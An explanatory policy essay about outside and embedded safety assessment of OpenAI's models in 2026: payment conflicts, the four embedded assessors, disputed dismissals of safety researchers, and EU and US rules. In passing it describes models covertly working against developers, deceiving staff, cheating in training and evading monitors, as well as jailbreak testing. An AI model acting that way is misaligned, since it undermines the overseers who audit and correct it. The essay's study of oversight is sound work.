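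OpenAI offers to pay all its third-party assessors, in money, in credits for using its models, or both, though some decline. Payment never depends on the result, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but the prospect of future work can still influence a tester, even if nobody threatens to withdraw it. Suppose a firm earns $300,000 for each assessment and hopes for four more from the same developer. If a harsh report raises the chance of losing that work by ten percentage points, it costs the firm $120,000 on average (0.1 × 4 × $300,000).

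OpenAI says it reviews testers' reports for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and points to work that METR, Apollo Research and Irregular published after this review. Those publications show that testers can get approval, but not how often OpenAI refused it or what it asked testers to change.

### The September promises

By September 2026, the attack on Hugging Face had made outside access to AI companies a public issue. Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with an employee's access. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then promised "employee-like access" on 12 September.

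Ten days later OpenAI published its priorities and principles for outside assessors, written by Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with external safety experts. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) explains that the document treats a safety case as an argument made up of safety claims. Each claim is a specific statement about a model, can be tested against evidence, and should name the risks and conditions it covers.

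OpenAI named four areas for assessment and seven principles for the work. The first area is safety cases, from training to public release. Assessors would examine whether the evidence is sound, whether staff followed the conditions in the safety case, and whether training rewards deception or getting around restrictions.

Another area, much closer to red teaming, covers OpenAI's safeguards. Assessors would attempt jailbreaks in the cyber and biological domains with "grey box" access, which usually means testers know part of how a system works. OpenAI also wants authorised tests, under realistic conditions, of how agents behave around access controls and isolated environments.

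For the coding assistant, a safety claim might be that no web page can make version 2.3 leak a password while the new filter is on. An assessor could attack the filter, but could also check whether the developer had kept it on for every customer, which an ordinary red team probably would not do.

The drawback is that the developer writes the claims. If the developer never claims that the assistant resists memory poisoning, an assessor who only checks claims has no reason to test for that attack. Assessors therefore need the right to ask which claims are missing.

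The plan gives developers time to fix problems before publication and lets them request redactions. In *Principles for Embedded Evaluations*, published on 30 September 2026, Apollo Research welcomed the commitments but warned that they "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions. Apollo also wants evaluators to verify or disprove developers' safety claims and to report publicly. It considers its principles a minimum and takes many of them from auditing in other high-stakes industries.

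### Four organisations inside OpenAI

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations:

| Assessor | What it examines | Agreed access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; selected models and training checkpoints, training data, monitoring systems and some staff |
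| Goodfire | Training runs, by studying what happens inside the models | Its researchers work inside OpenAI and use Goodfire's own platform |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks from early December; a handful of models with their raw reasoning, selected tests, and many transcripts |

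These assessments are much longer than most earlier ones. If Apollo's six people work full-time, they will spend a total of about 500 working days at OpenAI. The three people who reviewed the Hugging Face incident together spent 18 working days there.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most complete terms for outside testing. Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, takes no payment, but OpenAI covers computing costs and provides devices and desks. OpenAI must approve each team member and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what access it requested, what it received, and how any refusal affected its conclusions.

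Transluce has editorial control of its report, with two restrictions. OpenAI sees the report first and can request the removal of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although it will test at least one such model. If Transluce found that an internal model like the one behind the Hugging Face attack was deceiving OpenAI's staff, it couldn't publish that finding.

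The full, unredacted findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee, part of the board of the foundation that oversees OpenAI. Transluce can also take disputes there. This goes further than most agreements towards establishing who must act on findings, because the committee has authority over the company. But the terms Transluce describes do not require the committee to act, and its members belong to the organisation being assessed.

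Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes four questions: whether training encourages models to undermine control, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it happens during internal use, and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo has worked with OpenAI before, including on stress tests of training meant to prevent scheming. That experience should help Apollo find problems, but it may now have to judge methods it helped refine. For the same reason, financial auditors have strict rules about reviewing their own work.

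Apollo plans two public reports, under conditions described in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but may not ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

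Apollo calls this right to describe its own limits "meta-transparency". It is a clear improvement on the 2025 excerpts, which made the terms of the agreement confidential. A reader who knows that OpenAI removed the evidence for a conclusion can give that conclusion less weight, but still can't check it. Transluce will also document its working conditions using a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, which should make its report easier to compare with others.

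METR will set its own priorities within the training run that OpenAI selected. It can search for misbehaviour that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed, and design experiments to provoke further misbehaviour. The two organisations have also provisionally agreed on a separate assessment of the monitors.

Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to improve safety, though Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and mentions a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire's work may well make the models safer, but it isn't the same kind of outside check as METR's.

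### Is this "employee-like" access?

Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Critics interviewed for NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) agree. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, thinks only two of the four organisations seem free to talk to employees. None can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, where staff discuss problems.

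Apollo can talk freely only with OpenAI employees on an approved list. If anyone else at OpenAI contacts its team, Apollo has to involve the company before discussing anything substantive. Von Arx thinks interviews matter because employees know what an outsider has overlooked. The Hugging Face incident supports this argument, because some staff had seen warning signs that their leaders didn't know about. An assessor who looked only at the records those leaders thought relevant might have missed the signs too.

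OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It said that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list, and that it has a process for confirming what assessors learn informally. Ahmad argued that the assessors have deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models, which were chosen because they matter most for the safety claims.

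Selective access of this kind can be enough to test a particular claim. For example, METR can search one training run for cheating without seeing every Slack channel. But selective access is a poor way to discover a problem that nobody thought to make a claim about. Mowshowitz judges the whole programme similarly, calling the assessors credible and the work valuable but concluding that OpenAI has not met Altman's promise. OpenAI says the pilot fulfils commitments it made under a "White House Accord" and doesn't mention the promise.

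Transluce expects a broader assessment in early 2027, with deeper access, but the two sides have not settled the details.

### The dismissals connected with METR

According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), the Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. A week later the three, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, published a letter to OpenAI's safety committees denying that they had mishandled sensitive information.

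Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that OpenAI responded with an internal memo and a public statement. In the public statement, OpenAI described a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It added that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave no further details of what the researchers had done.

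*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) gives the researchers' account. Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. He said that talking to METR was his job and that nobody explained what he had done wrong. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring. According to the letter, he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing any material. He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

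The public evidence doesn't settle the dispute. OpenAI has not identified the information or the policy, and the researchers can't prove the company's motive. The accounts might be partly compatible, since someone could break a confidentiality rule while honestly trying to help an investigation. To judge whether the dismissal was fair, an outsider would need to see the messages, the rule, and any earlier instructions about what METR could receive.

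The effect on outside testing depends more on whether employees are afraid to speak than on who is right. The researchers wrote in their letter that former colleagues had become afraid to speak and work in ways that had been integral to the job. An assessor can ask for a missing set of transcripts only after learning that it exists, and an employee who fears dismissal is less likely to mention it. The researchers also urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors into the company.

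Employees on the approved list that OpenAI introduced in November know they have permission to talk to assessors, which might have prevented a dispute like Korbak's. But if anyone else approaches an assessor, the company will now presumably find out. A confidential way to reach assessors, at least for serious safety concerns, would reduce that problem without giving them access to every document.

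### How much control should a developer have?

Developers have good reasons, including security, to want some control over outside tests. The November assessors may see source code, unreleased models and records of how OpenAI's monitors work. A careless report could help a competitor steal the company's methods or help an attacker avoid the monitors. Screening the assessors can also protect their independence, for example by revealing that one of them holds shares in a rival.

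Accuracy is another good reason to let developers see findings before publication. Outsiders with little time can misread what they see, and the reviewers of the Hugging Face incident substantially revised their findings after each return visit. Their report would have been less accurate if they had published it after the first two days without letting OpenAI respond. Developers also need time to fix the flaws testers find. US CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent could have let criminals impersonate users, so it made sense to tell OpenAI first.

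All three reasons support letting a developer review a report before publication, but they don't justify a power to reject its conclusions. Redacting sensitive details is usually enough for security. A developer that thinks a finding is wrong can publish a reply next to it, and one that needs time to fix a problem needs only a delay with an end date.

A developer can also influence results without editing the report, by choosing testers who are unlikely to look where the problems are. For example, a firm that specialises in jailbreaks will probably not discover that a model cheats when used internally. The report will then omit the cheating, even though the developer may have chosen the firm for innocent reasons.

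Letting a company approve reports before publication can distort the public record even when every published report is true. Suppose outsiders write 40 reports on a company's models, half of them unfavourable. The company approves 19 of the 20 favourable reports and 12 of the 20 unfavourable ones, and blocks the rest, citing confidentiality. Readers see 31 reports, of which 39% are unfavourable instead of 50%. They can't correct for this unless they know how many reports are missing.

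Nobody publishes a count of blocked or heavily edited reports, so people outside the companies can't tell how large this effect is. A register of commissioned tests would help a great deal. The developer would list each test's tester and subject when the test began, and later add the report or the reason for its absence. This would reveal almost nothing useful to an attacker. Transluce's promise to publish its refused requests does something similar for a single assessment.

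### What European law requires

The European Union comes closest to requiring outside tests. Its AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which by default include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers of these models must evaluate them and carry out and document adversarial testing, which includes red teaming. The Act itself lets developers use their own staff for this.

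The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, goes further. Companies choose whether to sign it, and those that do can use it to show that they comply with the Act. A company that doesn't sign has to show compliance in another way. Signatories agree to have qualified, independent outside evaluators test a model in addition to their own teams, with two exceptions:

- The company can skip the outside evaluation if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one whose risks it has already assessed and accepted.
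- It can go ahead if it fails to find qualified evaluators despite an early search, such as a public call that stays open for 20 business days. It must then allow for the added uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

A new version of a model can be weaker than the last in ways its developer doesn't expect, so a developer that relied on the first exception would need evidence for each kind of risk. In Franco's tests, for example, Fable 5.1 was easier to break overall than Fable 5. The shortage of testers makes the second exception easier to use, but a company that offered evaluators only a few days and a strict usage limit would be at fault if none accepted.

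The code also covers tests after release. Signatories should give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access to the model, including its reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. They agree not to retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and not to delay publication by more than 30 business days except in unusual cases, such as when publishing would materially increase the risk. By contrast, OpenAI's 2025 excerpts required the company's approval for publication and set no deadline for giving it.

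Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these parts of the Act, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and can require the developer to provide access. The developer would then not choose the tester, pay for the test or decide on access. However, this power is for investigations, and the Commission doesn't have to use it before each release.

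### What American law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in force since January 2026, mostly requires disclosure. Large developers of the most advanced models must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they use third parties to assess both catastrophic risks and the measures against them. OpenAI uses its Frontier Governance Framework to meet this requirement.

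When a large developer releases a new model of this kind, it must also publish a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk and state how far third-party evaluators were involved, though it doesn't have to involve any. The law lets companies redact their documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why.

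The California law also protects employees who work on the risk of serious safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for reporting a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or people inside the company with authority to address it. The list does not include outside evaluators such as METR, so an employee who tells an embedded assessor about a danger may have less protection than one who tells the government. It is unclear whether these protections would have applied to the three researchers OpenAI dismissed.

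Federal law doesn't require developers to let outsiders test their models. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework under which the government could examine leading models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it creates no licensing requirement. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) argues that the result is a licensing system in practice.

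That argument has some force, because after the government's interventions over Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, a developer may not feel free to refuse a voluntary test. In early November, however, the administration was declining to release information about the framework, according to The Information. Outsiders therefore can't tell which tests the government runs, what results would concern it, or whether a developer can appeal. A government tester doesn't depend on the developer's money, but it can have political motives, which are hard to rule out when the testing is secret.

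### Bills and proposals

None of the proposals to require outside testing across the United States had become law by early December 2026. The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) reports that the act would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm third parties. The evaluators would answer to the government, so a developer could not drop them after an unwelcome finding. Most of the measures would not take effect for 18 months.

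Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed a different plan in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It would make risk assessments and outside testing mandatory for the leading developers, put evaluators inside their laboratories, and give the government power to block risky training. The power to block training would give someone outside the company the authority to act on a test result. It would also apply during training, when the warning signs of the Hugging Face attack appeared.

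OpenAI has asked for binding rules too. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) calls for mandatory national safety requirements based on what a model can do, and says the company will support state laws until Congress acts. Altman has argued for a federal framework built on safety cases. The companies have an interest in the details, since a rule requiring an elaborate safety case is easier for a large developer to satisfy than for a small one. They would also benefit from rules that bind their competitors.

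A legal duty to hire an outside tester would achieve little unless the law also regulated how testers are chosen and how they work. A developer that could still choose the firm, limit it to three days and edit its report could comply without learning much. Government evaluators avoid some of these problems, but they would need people with rare skills, and the existing institutes and non-profits are already short of time with each model. Congress would have to fund the government evaluators as well as authorise them.
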